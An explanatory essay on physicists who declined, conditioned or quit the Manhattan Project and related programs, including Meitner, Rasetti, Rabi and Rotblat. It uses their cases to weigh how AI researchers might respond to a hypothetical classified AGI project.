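# Scientists who refused or quit secret weapons programs, and where they went

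## What it means to refuse a secret program

Since the early 1940s a small number of scientists have turned down, quit or defected from secret weapons programs. They include physicists whom the United States asked to build the atomic and hydrogen bombs, biologists in the American and Soviet germ weapons programs, and AI researchers who resigned in 2026 over classified military contracts. Their cases bear on a still hypothetical question: if a government asked AI researchers to move into a classified project, how many would refuse, and what would that change?

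Opinion research gives only a rough idea. In 2020 researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies technology and security, asked 160 AI professionals how they felt about working on Department of Defense projects. According to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020), 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative. That survey is six years old, and having an opinion about Pentagon money is very different from deciding to work at a closed site and stop publishing. More recently, in April 2026, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging the company to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. The historical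 cases are few and old, but they involve people who actually had to choose whether to take part.

A secret AGI project is a hypothetical classified government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which a government brings all AGI development into a single project under its direct control. Centralization and secrecy are separate choices, but people tend to discuss them together because the usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project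 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

The comparison has an obvious weak point. Kenneth Nichols, who was deputy to the Manhattan Project's director, General Leslie Groves, doubted that the United States could ever carry out so large a project in secret in peacetime, and added that nobody should let it (Voices of the Manhattan Project, *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview, Part 3*). However, some work on frontier AI is already secret on a smaller scale. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models, and a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government.

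### Classification, clearance and compartmentalization

Classification is a government's decision to restrict who may see information because its release could harm national security. The American rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets three levels according to the damage disclosure could cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Officials may classify scientific and technological matters as well as weapons and war plans, but not basic research that has no clear relation to national security. The information must also belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. Under this order, a company's AI research does not become classifiable merely because it is dangerous, but it could if the company did the work for the government.

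A security clearance makes a named person eligible to see classified information but does not by itself grant access, as the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains. The government can withdraw it. *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*, from ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system, gives three requirements for access: a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement, and a "need-to-know", meaning that the person's duties require the information. Compartmentalization organizes work around need-to-know, so that each worker learns only what their task requires. Two people with identical clearances may work in adjacent rooms and not be allowed to discuss their jobs with each other. For exceptionally sensitive matters, a few senior officials can also create special access programs, which have stricter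 entry conditions than is usual for information at the same level of secrecy.

Suppose an agency wants to hire a machine learning researcher for a classified project today. According to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide that RAND researchers wrote for the US government, the agency first makes a conditional job offer and sponsors her for a clearance. She fills in a questionnaire about her past, investigators check it, and an official decides whether she is eligible. She can see classified material only after she has been found eligible and has signed the secrecy agreement. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) reports that the process typically takes several months for a Secret clearance and six months to over a year for the most restricted Top Secret access. A recruiter may give her an unclassified outline,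 and she may guess the rest, but she has to say yes, at least provisionally, well before anyone may tell her exactly what she will be building.

If she later quits, the US government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* still binds her. It commits her to "never divulge" classified information without authorization, both while she has access and "at all times thereafter". She must return every classified document, and any royalties from an unauthorized disclosure go to the government. Some of the criminal statutes that back the agreement carry up to ten years in prison. She can tell a newspaper that she resigned, but not why if the reason is classified. The agreement preserves her right to report lawbreaking or a danger to public safety to Congress or an inspector general, but such a complaint may never become public.

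One Manhattan Project recruiter broke the rule. The physicist Richard Feynman was a graduate student at Princeton when a colleague, Bob Wilson, told him about a secret job separating uranium isotopes for a bomb. Wilson was not supposed to tell anybody, but was sure that Feynman would join once he knew what it was. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls saying no and going back to his thesis "for about three minutes". He then changed his mind because Germany might build the weapon first, and by four o'clock that afternoon he had a desk and was calculating. Both decisions depended on his knowing the purpose of the work.

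Most of the project's workforce had no such chance to refuse on principle, because they did not know they were building a weapon. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves had workers told only what they needed to know, and they could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico where the bomb was designed, insisted on an exception for its scientists' weekly colloquia. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project separated its uranium, senior staff knew what they were separating but little about the bomb, and by Feynman's account the people below them did not know what they were doing. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, many learned what they had been working on from the radio after Hiroshima.

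Secrecy was not the only thing that kept people at their posts. *Scientists in uniform*, an account of the soldiers with technical training who served at Los Alamos, describes a group who ran punched-card calculators under Feynman without knowing what the numbers meant. Feynman got special permission to tell them, and he remembered that they were excited to learn it. As soldiers in wartime they could hardly have quit, so the episode is weak evidence about free choice, but it does suggest that telling people more about their work can strengthen their commitment as well as weaken it.

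### Refusal, departure and other exits

Refusal here means turning down a request to join a program before starting work on it, though popular accounts often use the word for several different acts. Departure means leaving after having worked in the program, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did when he left Los Alamos. When someone refuses, the program loses a possible recruit, who usually knows few of its secrets. Someone who departs leaves a task half finished and has knowledge that the authorities will want to protect, which gives them a motive to watch or punish the leaver.

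Conditional participation means agreeing to work only if the program meets stated terms, or only in a limited role such as consultant. It is the easiest position to miscount, because a scientist who declines a full-time post and then advises on the design may appear as an objector in one book and a contributor in another. Companies can set conditions too. In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic insisted on keeping contract limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

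A defector leaves a secret program for another country and tells its government what the program does. The law treats this far more severely than quitting. One statute reprinted in the ISOO booklet allows life imprisonment or death for passing defense information to a foreign government. A scientist who resigns and criticizes the program at home is not a defector, even if a former employer says otherwise.

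Dismissal covers people who were fired or had their clearance withdrawn. Oppenheimer is the best-known example. After the war he opposed the hydrogen bomb, and the government revoked his clearance following a security hearing. Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists' Moral and Ethical Responsibilities* compares him with Rotblat, describing both as men who knew the danger of their work and "chose different paths". The moral comparison is reasonable, but it needs care as evidence about refusal, because Rotblat chose to leave while Oppenheimer lost access he had wanted to keep.

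Some people would be missing from a secret project without having made any of these choices. Only US citizens can obtain the clearances, which excludes a significant portion of AI experts working in America. The Institute for Law & AI adds that drug-use standards may disqualify or discourage others, and that stock options and similar holdings can create conflicts of interest under federal rules. A project could therefore fail to hire most of the people it wanted even if hardly anyone refused, and an outsider who knew only how many had joined could not tell how many had refused.

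### Why the historical record is biased

The known cases are not a representative sample of the scientists whom governments approached. The offers were secret, and the archives opened slowly. After the war, American officials declassified Manhattan Project documents one by one instead of by subject, and *The early development of neutron diffraction* attributes some lasting confusion about which physicists got their results first to the delays. Scientists at least had an interest in claiming their published results, whereas a man who told a recruiter that he could not leave his students, but privately thought the work was wrong, had good reason to keep quiet. If Feynman had stuck with his thesis and never become famous, his refusal would probably be unknown too.

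Fame also determines whose choices historians can study, because famous people leave papers and give interviews. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, observes that histories of the Manhattan Project have emphasized the scientists' virtuoso performance, especially at Los Alamos. Yet the project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Popular culture narrows the focus further. *Rethinking the beginning of the 'nuclear age' through telling feminist nuclear stories* treats as typical a television drama in which a male physicist has the decisive idea while alone in the desert at night. If a technician quit Oak Ridge out of conscience, the files would record it only as staff turnover, if at all.

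Motive is also hard to establish, because scientists often explained themselves decades later, when they knew how events had turned out and how the public had judged them. Feynman's account of those three minutes appeared in print in 1976, more than thirty years after the event. German physicists had even more freedom in what they said, because much of the original data on their wartime uranium project stayed classified in American custody until the 1970s. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* points out that survivors such as Werner Heisenberg could meanwhile make technical claims that nobody could independently check. Late testimony may still be true, but a letter or diary from the week of the decision is better evidence, and where only a memoir exists, the stated motive remains one possibility among several.

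All this tilts the sample toward eminent people with reasons they were proud to give. They probably had better alternatives than the average recruit and were harder to replace. We can't calculate a refusal rate because we don't know how many people were asked or how many said no. The cases can still show what happened to individuals who refused or left, and how their absence affected the programs.

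### Four questions for each case

One of four questions for comparing these cases is why the scientist refused. A scientist may object to the weapon itself, to the government that would own it, to secrecy, or merely to a move that would wreck a career or a family. The motive affects what terms the scientist would accept. Someone who dislikes secrecy might take the job if allowed to publish, while a pacifist would turn it down on any terms.

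A scientist's outside option is the best work they could get after refusing or leaving. A professor who can return to a university laboratory gives up much less than a specialist whose only possible employer is the state. The penalty is separate and covers what the authorities or colleagues did in response, such as withdrawing a clearance, cutting off funds or making an arrest. It may be much lighter or heavier than the person feared at the time.

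Whether a refusal slowed the program is the hardest question to answer, because it requires a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. Alexander Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over a military contract, judged in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, but that the threatened exit of a few hard-to-replace people might sway its chief executive. According to Goldberg, Groves considered the scientists' contributions to the bomb project crucial, but only one of many critical components. The two views are compatible, because a program can depend heavily on a few people and still lose little time when one of them leaves, if a deputy knows the work or the real bottleneck is a factory. The eminence of the person who left is therefore poor evidence of delay. The schedule before and after the departure, and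 who took over the task, are better evidence.

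## Physicists who declined to join the atomic bomb project, 1941 to 1943

Most of the physicists asked to work on the atomic bomb between 1941 and 1943 agreed, many because they feared that Germany would build one first. The few who declined have had admirers since, but their reasons were more mixed than Watkins (2011) suggests by calling them "the secular saints of our times" in *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb*. Some objected to the weapon, though one of them also hated working in large teams. Another physicist thought radar would do more to win the war, and another doubted that a bomb was possible.

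### Lise Meitner in Stockholm

Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist of Jewish descent, had helped make the bomb conceivable. She worked in Berlin for three decades, until Nazi racial laws drove her out in 1938 and she settled in Stockholm. That December her former collaborator Otto Hahn wrote to her that bombarding uranium with neutrons had produced barium, an element a little over half as heavy. She and her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a large amount of energy, a process they called fission.

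In 1943 Frisch was one of the British scientists bound for Los Alamos, and Meitner was invited to join them. Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes* quotes her answer as "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* and the Nuclear Museum print the same sentence, but it seems to come from a single book, Ruth Lewin Sime's 1996 biography. Frisch, a closer witness, confirms in *Lise Meitner* (1970), a memoir for the Royal Society, that she turned down the invitation to work on the bomb and "hoped till the end that it would prove impossible", though she feared that it would not.

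Sime, quoted by Watkins, attributes Meitner's refusal to "a deep revulsion". Watkins connects it with the First World War, when Meitner volunteered as an X-ray nurse with the Austrian army. Frisch describes her working up to twenty hours a day with poor equipment, among wounded Polish soldiers whose language she did not speak. The connection is plausible but is a biographer's inference.

Lise Meitner had good personal reasons to join the project, which makes it more convincing that she refused on moral grounds. She was in her mid-sixties and had a post at the Nobel Institute for Physics in Stockholm, but she had few students and felt isolated. At Los Alamos she would have worked with first-rate colleagues again, including her nephew. She stayed in Stockholm and was not officially penalized for refusing. She spent half of 1946 as a visiting professor in Washington, where the American press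 named her Woman of the Year and, as she put it, made her a celebrity for having "left Germany with the bomb in her purse". Sweden's atomic energy committee then set up a small laboratory for her, and she later moved to one that was building an experimental reactor, so her objection did not extend to nuclear technology in general. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran American nuclear weapons work, gave her a share of its Enrico Fermi Prize.

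### Franco Rasetti in Quebec

Franco Rasetti's work also helped make the bomb possible. In 1934 he was part of Enrico Fermi's group in Rome when it discovered that slowed neutrons are much better at causing nuclear reactions. The first reactors depended on this effect. Most of the group left Italy after the racial laws of 1938. Rasetti was not a target of those laws, but he detested what the country had become. In 1939 he moved to Laval University in Quebec City, which wanted him to build a physics department almost from nothing. *Franco Rasetti* (Ouellet, 2023) gives his salary there as $5,000 a year. Once Italy entered the war, he was an enemy alien and needed police permission to leave Quebec.

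Rasetti never had an offer from Los Alamos, although Watkins writes as if Rasetti had stayed behind while Fermi's team went to the Manhattan Project. He said in a 1968 newspaper interview, reprinted in Ouellet's book, that he would have refused to join the project if asked. The people running a British-led laboratory at the University of Montreal did approach him. Its director, Hans von Halban, wanted to use heavy water to slow neutrons and produce a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen that absorbs fewer neutrons than the ordinary kind. Halban had rescued about 185 kilograms of it, nearly the whole world supply, from France. The laboratory was therefore working on a reactor, although it was part of Britain's secret nuclear weapons program.

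The sources disagree about when Rasetti received the offer. Ouellet dates it to September 1942, while Battimelli's obituary, *Franco Rasetti* (2002), dates it to early 1943. uniaktuell's *A nuclear explosion in the soul* supports September, but its author co-edited the Italian edition of Ouellet's biography, so the two sources aren't independent. On either date, the laboratory Rasetti turned down had barely started.

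The accounts also differ on how hard Halban tried to recruit Rasetti. According to Ouellet, Halban and the Czech physicist George Placzek brought Rasetti to Montreal, offered him excellent conditions and a tempting salary, and persisted until he told them it was useless to insist. In *Interview with Franco Rasetti* (Goodstein, 2002), which records a conversation from 1982, Rasetti remembered only that they asked, he said no, "and that was that". He added that nobody put pressure on him. Both versions could be true if he meant that the authorities left him alone, even though an enemy alien in wartime had more to fear from them than most people.

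Battimelli gives two reasons for Rasetti's refusal: he objected on ethical grounds to using science for destruction, and he disliked large, controlled enterprises. The best early evidence for the ethical reason is a 1946 letter to his friend Enrico Persico, reproduced in Ouellet's book. In it Rasetti calls the new uses of physics monstrous and says that few sights disgust him as much as physicists working under military guard on weapons for the next war. But he wrote this after Hiroshima, so it cannot show exactly what he thought in 1942. In the same letter he complains that physics has lost its free and international character, and praises paleontology because anyone can do it with little more than a hammer and chisel. Larkin Kerwin, who studied under Rasetti at Laval, gave a different account, saying that Rasetti was not a pacifist in the usual sense and just thought war was stupid.

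Evidence beyond the obituary also supports Rasetti's dislike of big organizations. At Laval he built more than sixty particle counters by himself to measure the lifetime of the muon, a short-lived particle found in cosmic rays. In 1958 Euratom, the European nuclear energy agency, offered him the directorship of a new research center. He refused without hesitation, although the job did not involve weapons. He told his old colleague Edoardo Amaldi that he had no taste for a job that consisted of organizing and fighting with people. He might well have turned Montreal down even if its work had been purely peaceful, so he is a less clear example of conscience than his reputation suggests.

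Rasetti had an unusually good alternative to bomb work. Laval was scientifically isolated, but it protected him during the war and could hardly replace him afterwards. By 1946 he had used the shortage of physicists to negotiate eight months' vacation a year on full pay. He then had offers from three American universities at once, and in 1947 he chose Johns Hopkins. He held a chair of physics there but spent most of his research time on trilobites, extinct sea creatures he had started collecting in Quebec. In 1952 he received the Charles Doolittle Walcott medal, which uniaktuell describes as the highest prize in that field, and he later became an authority on alpine flowers. He also accepted his share of the $300,000 that the US government paid the Rome group for its patent on slow neutrons.

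According to uniaktuell, Rasetti suffered a breakdown in 1973, at the age of 72, and shouted about the bomb in the corridors of a psychiatric hospital in Florence. Although he had refused to work on the bomb, he felt guilty because of what he had helped to discover in 1934.

### Max Born in Edinburgh

Watkins reports that Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, resisted attempts to recruit him for the British bomb project because the work seemed to him "so horrible". Born had moved to Britain after losing his post in Göttingen under the Nazi laws of 1933. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics site, he held a chair at the University of Edinburgh from 1936 until he retired in 1953.

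Born was not a pacifist. He wanted Hitler's regime destroyed and believed that only force could do it. But he rejected the idea of breaking Germany by killing ordinary people in their homes, which he called "absurd and detestable". He objected to bombing civilians by any means, and this objection would have applied to the atomic bomb whoever owned it. He made these statements after the event, but he seems to have acted on the same view at the time, because when the project approached Klaus Fuchs, a younger refugee physicist in his department, Born advised him to refuse as well. Fuchs accepted, and later passed the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union.

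The refusal did not damage Born's career. He already had a permanent chair and a research program on solids and liquids unrelated to fission, and he spent the next decade building a school of physicists in Edinburgh. He did not condemn those who chose otherwise. In *Physics in my Generation* he wrote that the motives of the people who developed nuclear explosives were "certainly above reproach", and noted that many of them had simply been drafted. He became more outspoken with age, and in 1957 he signed a public pledge against nuclear weapons work.

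Watkins also describes a much less famous refuser, Leon Katz, a Polish-born Canadian who finished his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 1942. Katz went to work for Westinghouse in Pittsburgh, where he improved the accuracy of the US Navy's large guns, and turned down an offer to join the bomb project. Watkins doesn't say why he refused. Katz was obviously willing to do other war work, and he may have disliked the bomb or merely preferred the job he had. He later became a professor at the University of Saskatchewan.

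### Isidor Rabi and radar

Isidor Rabi declined when Oppenheimer, an old friend, asked him to be associate director of Los Alamos. He preferred to keep the same position at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose misleading name hid the main American effort to develop radar. Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, quotes his reply: "I'm very serious about this war. We could lose it with insufficient radar."

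This was a reasonable judgment given what people knew then. Radar was already helping to fight enemy aircraft and submarines, while nobody knew whether a bomb would work or be ready before the war ended. Robert Bacher, a physicist at the Radiation Laboratory, remembered that many people there thought it crazy to "take people off radar and put them on this fool's project". Lamperti thinks events proved them right, since radar was essential to victory and the atomic bomb was not. His view is easier to defend for the war against Germany, which surrendered before the first bomb was ready, than for the war against Japan.

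Rabi had other reasons for declining. His wife did not want to go to New Mexico, and the couple thought the move would be bad for their children. He also disliked the idea of the weapon. He said he had opposed bombing since the early 1930s, when he saw photographs of a Japanese air raid on a suburb of Shanghai: "You drop a bomb and it falls on the just and ..."

In a letter of February 26, 1943, Oppenheimer answered Rabi's objection that he did not want three centuries of physics to culminate in a bomb, so Rabi evidently raised it at the time and did not just think of it later. Oppenheimer wrote that he would take a different stand if he saw the project that way, but to him it was mainly a weapon of some importance in a war. Few refusals in this period have written evidence of a moral objection from the month it was made.

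Even so, the objection did not determine what Rabi did. He visited Los Alamos regularly as a consultant, and in July 1945 he watched the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. He knew that his radar work had also helped aircraft bomb German cities, and he admitted to Lamperti's sources that he "didn't mind so much bombing Germans because they were Nazis". He accepted the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki because he believed they had shortened the war. His belief in radar explains all of this behavior, while his moral objection explains only part of it and probably just made it easier to reach a decision he would have made anyway. A count of refusals should list him as a conditional participant, because he turned down a full-time post but advised the project.

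Declining to join the project did not hurt Isidor Rabi's career. He won the 1944 Nobel Prize in Physics for research he had done before the war, and after the war he served on the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission.

### The dispute over uniforms

Rabi influenced Los Alamos more by arguing about how to run it than by refusing to join. Groves, an Army engineer, originally planned a military laboratory whose scientists would be commissioned as officers. Oppenheimer saw no great harm in this and took the first steps toward becoming a lieutenant colonel.

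Rabi and Bacher told Oppenheimer that an Army laboratory would not work. Junior researchers have to be able to tell senior ones that an experiment is wrong, and the two men believed a chain of command would make this harder. They also feared that the laboratory would lose control over its scientific decisions. They could point to their own workplace, the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, as an alternative, since it did secret military research under a civilian contract. On February 1, 1943, Oppenheimer passed their demands to James Conant, the chemist overseeing the project's science. He warned that without concessions he would lose the men from MIT, and that others who had already agreed to come might reconsider.

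Groves and Conant replied in a letter dated February 25, 1943 (*Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*), which split the work into two periods. During the first, for experimental studies, the laboratory would run "on a strictly civilian basis" under a contract between the War Department and the University of California. During the second, for large-scale experiments with dangerous material, the scientific and engineering staff would be commissioned officers. The change could not happen before January 1, 1944, and nobody hired as a civilian would be obliged to accept a commission.

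The letter also divided authority on the site. Oppenheimer was responsible for the scientific work and for secrecy among the civilians and their families. A separate commanding officer managed the soldiers, the housing and the fence, and his guards were to enforce the secrecy precautions that Oppenheimer thought necessary. Groves kept overall executive control of the project, so the physicists were far from independent, but they would take their daily orders from another physicist.

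Groves and Conant told Oppenheimer he could show the letter, in effect a written offer of terms, to people he was trying to recruit. It did not mention an atomic bomb, but it said that the laboratory would develop and manufacture "an instrument of war" and that the president had given the project the highest priority. A physicist who read it knew much more about the job than most Manhattan Project workers ever did.

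Bacher agreed to lead experimental physics at Los Alamos, but told Oppenheimer to treat his letter of acceptance as his resignation, effective on the day the laboratory became military. When January 1944 came, Groves did not use the clause to militarize the laboratory, and the scientific staff worked under the university's contract until the end of the war. The senior scientists stayed civilians, while the soldiers who worked alongside them remained under military discipline. Once the laboratory was running, Groves had little to gain by militarizing it, and he stood to lose at least one of its leaders.

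Setting terms for joining clearly did more to change how the project worked than refusing did. Meitner's and Rasetti's refusals only kept the two of them out of it, while Rabi and Bacher changed the conditions for everybody. Rabi and Bacher had leverage because Oppenheimer still had a laboratory to staff and needed people from MIT in particular. They could also risk losing the argument, as both had important war work to go back to. A recruit without such a position would have had much less bargaining power, so their success is weak evidence of what an ordinary scientist could have demanded.

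The terms probably helped to produce the bomb, and they were never meant to prevent it. Lamperti similarly argues that the strict compartmentalization Groves wanted would have delayed the bomb, so Oppenheimer and others helped the project by resisting it. Scientists who objected to secrecy or Army discipline could thus win real concessions and leave the program stronger, but this sort of bargain offered nothing to those who objected to the weapon itself.

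### Hans Bethe's early doubts

Hans Bethe, a German-born theorist at Cornell University, first refused to work on the bomb for practical rather than moral reasons. He had lost his job at Tübingen in 1933 because his mother was Jewish, and after the fall of France he was desperate to do something against the Nazis. But he recalls in PBS's *Scientists and Mathematicians in America* that he "completely refused" to take part because the weapon seemed such a distant prospect.

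Niels Bohr, the leading atomic physicist of the time, had shared his doubt. According to a lecture on Bohr in The New York Review of Books, Bohr went home to Denmark in 1939 not expecting anyone to turn fission into an explosive soon. The doubt was mainly about engineering. A physicist could accept that a chain reaction was possible in principle and still think that a country at war had better uses for its scientists than trying to obtain the material for one.

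In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer invited Bethe to join a small group in Berkeley that would work on the bomb's design. Bethe agreed, and stopped in Chicago on the drive west to pick up his friend Edward Teller. At the university there, he saw the atomic pile, an early form of reactor, that Fermi was developing. Seeing it convinced him that the bomb would probably work. Within a year he was head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

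If Bethe had never gone to Chicago, his early refusal might now appear on lists of scientists who would not build the bomb. But he stayed away only while he believed the weapon was impossible, whereas Meitner hoped it was impossible and would have stayed away even if it was not. Technical progress can remove a doubt like Bethe's, but it makes an objection like Meitner's more urgent. In 1950, Bethe did refuse on moral grounds to work on the hydrogen bomb.

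### Whether the work slowed down

As Watkins argues, nobody could have built the bomb if no scientist had been willing to work on it. But the project needed only enough good people, and it had them. There is no good evidence that any one of these absences delayed it.

Meitner was a great experimentalist, but the British team that went to Los Alamos without her included Frisch, who understood fission as well as she did. Born specialized by then in the theory of solids and liquids. His department still supplied the project with Fuchs, and if Fuchs had followed Born's advice, it might have slowed the Soviet bomb more than the American one. Bethe's doubts ended before Los Alamos opened. Rabi's absence is the most likely to have hurt the project, since Oppenheimer badly wanted his judgment in managing the laboratory. But Rabi supplied a fair amount of it as a consultant, and Bacher, who came from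 the same radar laboratory, took on much of the experimental side.

Rasetti might have mattered more in Montreal, where the staff was smaller and Halban needed exactly his knowledge of neutrons, though the laboratory did have another member of the Rome group, Bruno Pontecorvo. The laboratory's main problem was a lack of American support, which one more excellent physicist could not have made up for. Ouellet writes that the Americans withheld the support the British had been counting on, and that the research led to a working reactor only after the war.

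Security officers may have excluded as many physicists as refused on grounds of conscience. Lamperti describes how Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, had four of Oppenheimer's students excluded from the bomb project in 1943 because of their politics, although Oppenheimer and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence wanted at least some of them at Los Alamos. The laboratory also managed without them. More physicists certainly refused than we know of, but it would take very many more to compare with the thousands who joined.

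Lamperti argues that by taking physicists away from radar, Oppenheimer must have lengthened the war against Germany to some extent. He does not estimate by how much, which would be hard to do, but on this view Rabi did more for the Allied war effort in Massachusetts than he could have done in New Mexico.

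## Scientists who left Los Alamos before the bomb was finished, 1943 to 1945

Only a handful of scientists are known to have chosen to leave Los Alamos before the first atomic bomb was ready. Edward Condon and Felix Bloch left in 1943, mainly because they disliked the secrecy and the military atmosphere. Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. He became the most famous of them, but his departure was more complicated than the usual story suggests.

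### Edward Condon and the secrecy rules

Oppenheimer chose Condon as his deputy at Los Alamos. Condon had managed a large industrial research laboratory at Westinghouse, and Los Alamos needed that experience. According to *Here's your damned organization chart*, the original plan was for about 100 physicists, but by May 1943 the laboratory had outgrown that plan and was struggling to settle on an administrative structure.

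Condon resigned within six weeks of starting. The immediate quarrel was over compartmentalization. Groves had objected to Oppenheimer talking to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory at the University of Chicago, and Condon was upset that Oppenheimer did not stand up to Groves. Condon did not know that Oppenheimer was still waiting for his own security clearance, which made it a bad time to confront Groves. The terms that Rabi and Bacher had won earlier that year kept the scientists at Los Alamos out of uniform, but Groves still controlled what those scientists could tell the project's other sites.

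In his resignation letter, Condon wrote that he would be more useful to the war effort at Westinghouse, and that the security measures worried him so much that he would become depressed and ineffective. The letter contains no objection to the bomb, and his later work is consistent with that. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Edward Condon*, he spent the rest of the war as a consultant at Berkeley on the separation of uranium, which supplied the explosive material for one type of bomb. The work was part-time and ran from August 1943 to February 1945. Condon therefore quit Los Alamos but remained a conditional participant in the project.

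Leaving Los Alamos did Condon no immediate harm. But in June 1945, when he wanted to attend a celebration at the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow, Groves had the State Department revoke his passport. In March 1948, a congressional committee began a public attack on him, as Wang recounts in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (2001).

### Felix Bloch's move to radar

Felix Bloch, a Swiss-born physicist at Stanford University, was a natural recruit for Los Alamos because he had already measured the energies of the neutrons that fission releases. In the American Institute of Physics' 1968 *Interview of Felix Bloch*, he recalled wondering before he arrived whether he could live in a military atmosphere, but feeling a duty to try.

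Felix Bloch reached Los Alamos in the summer of 1943 and found that the theoretical work in Bethe's group did not interest him. He moved to a small group under Seth Neddermeyer that was studying implosion, the use of ordinary explosives to squeeze the bomb's core. Many colleagues doubted that the explosives could produce the necessary speeds and pressures. Bloch did theoretical and experimental work showing that they could, and then felt that he had nothing more to contribute. He also hated the constant surveillance and the opening of his mail. In November 1943 he left, to Oppenheimer's annoyance, for the Radio Research Laboratory at Harvard, which worked on ways to defeat German radar. He found it a great relief to live in a city as a civilian.

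Bloch left mostly for non-moral reasons. He disliked the place and the work, and he went straight to another military laboratory. Another reason he gave was that he had joined only because he feared Germany might get the bomb first, and he had come to think this unlikely, though he had no real evidence. Rotblat reasoned in much the same way a year later, with better information. Bloch gave his explanation a quarter of a century after he left, and he acknowledged that some of it might be rationalization.

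At Harvard he learned radio techniques that he needed for his postwar research on nuclear magnetic resonance, a way of studying atomic nuclei with magnetic fields and radio waves. He shared the 1952 Nobel Prize in Physics for that research.

### Why Joseph Rotblat joined

Rotblat was a physicist from Warsaw who came to Liverpool in April 1939 to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. In August he went home to fetch his wife, Tola. She was recovering from acute appendicitis, and her doctors persuaded him that she was not fit to travel. He returned alone, on what his biographer describes as the last train through Berlin before the German attack on Poland (Brown, 2025, *The physicist who fought war and cancer*).

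Rotblat had already worked out that a uranium bomb might be possible, and the idea tormented him. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, which the historian Martin Sherwin conducted in 1989, he recalls asking his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on it. Wertenstein said that he would not, but that Rotblat had to consult his own conscience. Poland's rapid defeat led Rotblat to decide that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using such a weapon, and he asked Chadwick to let him start research.

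When Britain and the United States agreed in 1943 to pool their work, the terms limited the British team to British subjects. Officials gave several refugee physicists citizenship almost overnight. Rotblat declined citizenship because he meant to return to Poland after the war, and his colleagues sailed without him. Two weeks later Chadwick, who had persuaded Groves to make an exception, cabled him to follow.

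### The request to leave

In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his 1985 essay, Rotblat describes a "disagreeable shock" in March 1944. He was living with the Chadwicks at Los Alamos when Groves came to dinner and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, whose pact with Hitler had opened the way for the invasion of Poland, but he felt that Groves was betraying an ally. Thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and Rotblat had thought he was working to prevent a Nazi victory.

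Niels Bohr added to Rotblat's unease. Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to listen to the BBC news on a special radio, and sometimes stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West. Rotblat could also see how slowly the work was going despite all the money and manpower the Americans were spending. If the bomb was this hard for them to build, he reasoned, Germany was unlikely to build one first.

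By Rotblat's dating, Chadwick told him in October 1944 of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave. Chadwick disagreed with his reasons and warned that the request would cause unpleasantness with the Americans, but passed it on to Captain Peer de Silva, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos.

Chadwick told Rotblat that de Silva had shown him a thick dossier portraying Rotblat as a spy. It described a plan, arranged with a contact in Santa Fe, for Rotblat to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. It also contained an accusation that he had left a blank check to finance a communist cell. The story had a small basis in fact. Rotblat had been visiting a woman in Santa Fe, whom the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* identifies as Elspeth Bobbs. He said that he was helping someone in distress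 and that Chadwick knew about every visit, but the meetings still broke a security rule.

The agents had included dates and details of conversations in their dossier, so Rotblat could prove that some of the meetings had never happened. De Silva admitted that the dossier was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened Rotblat with arrest if he did. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to give a personal reason, that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland.

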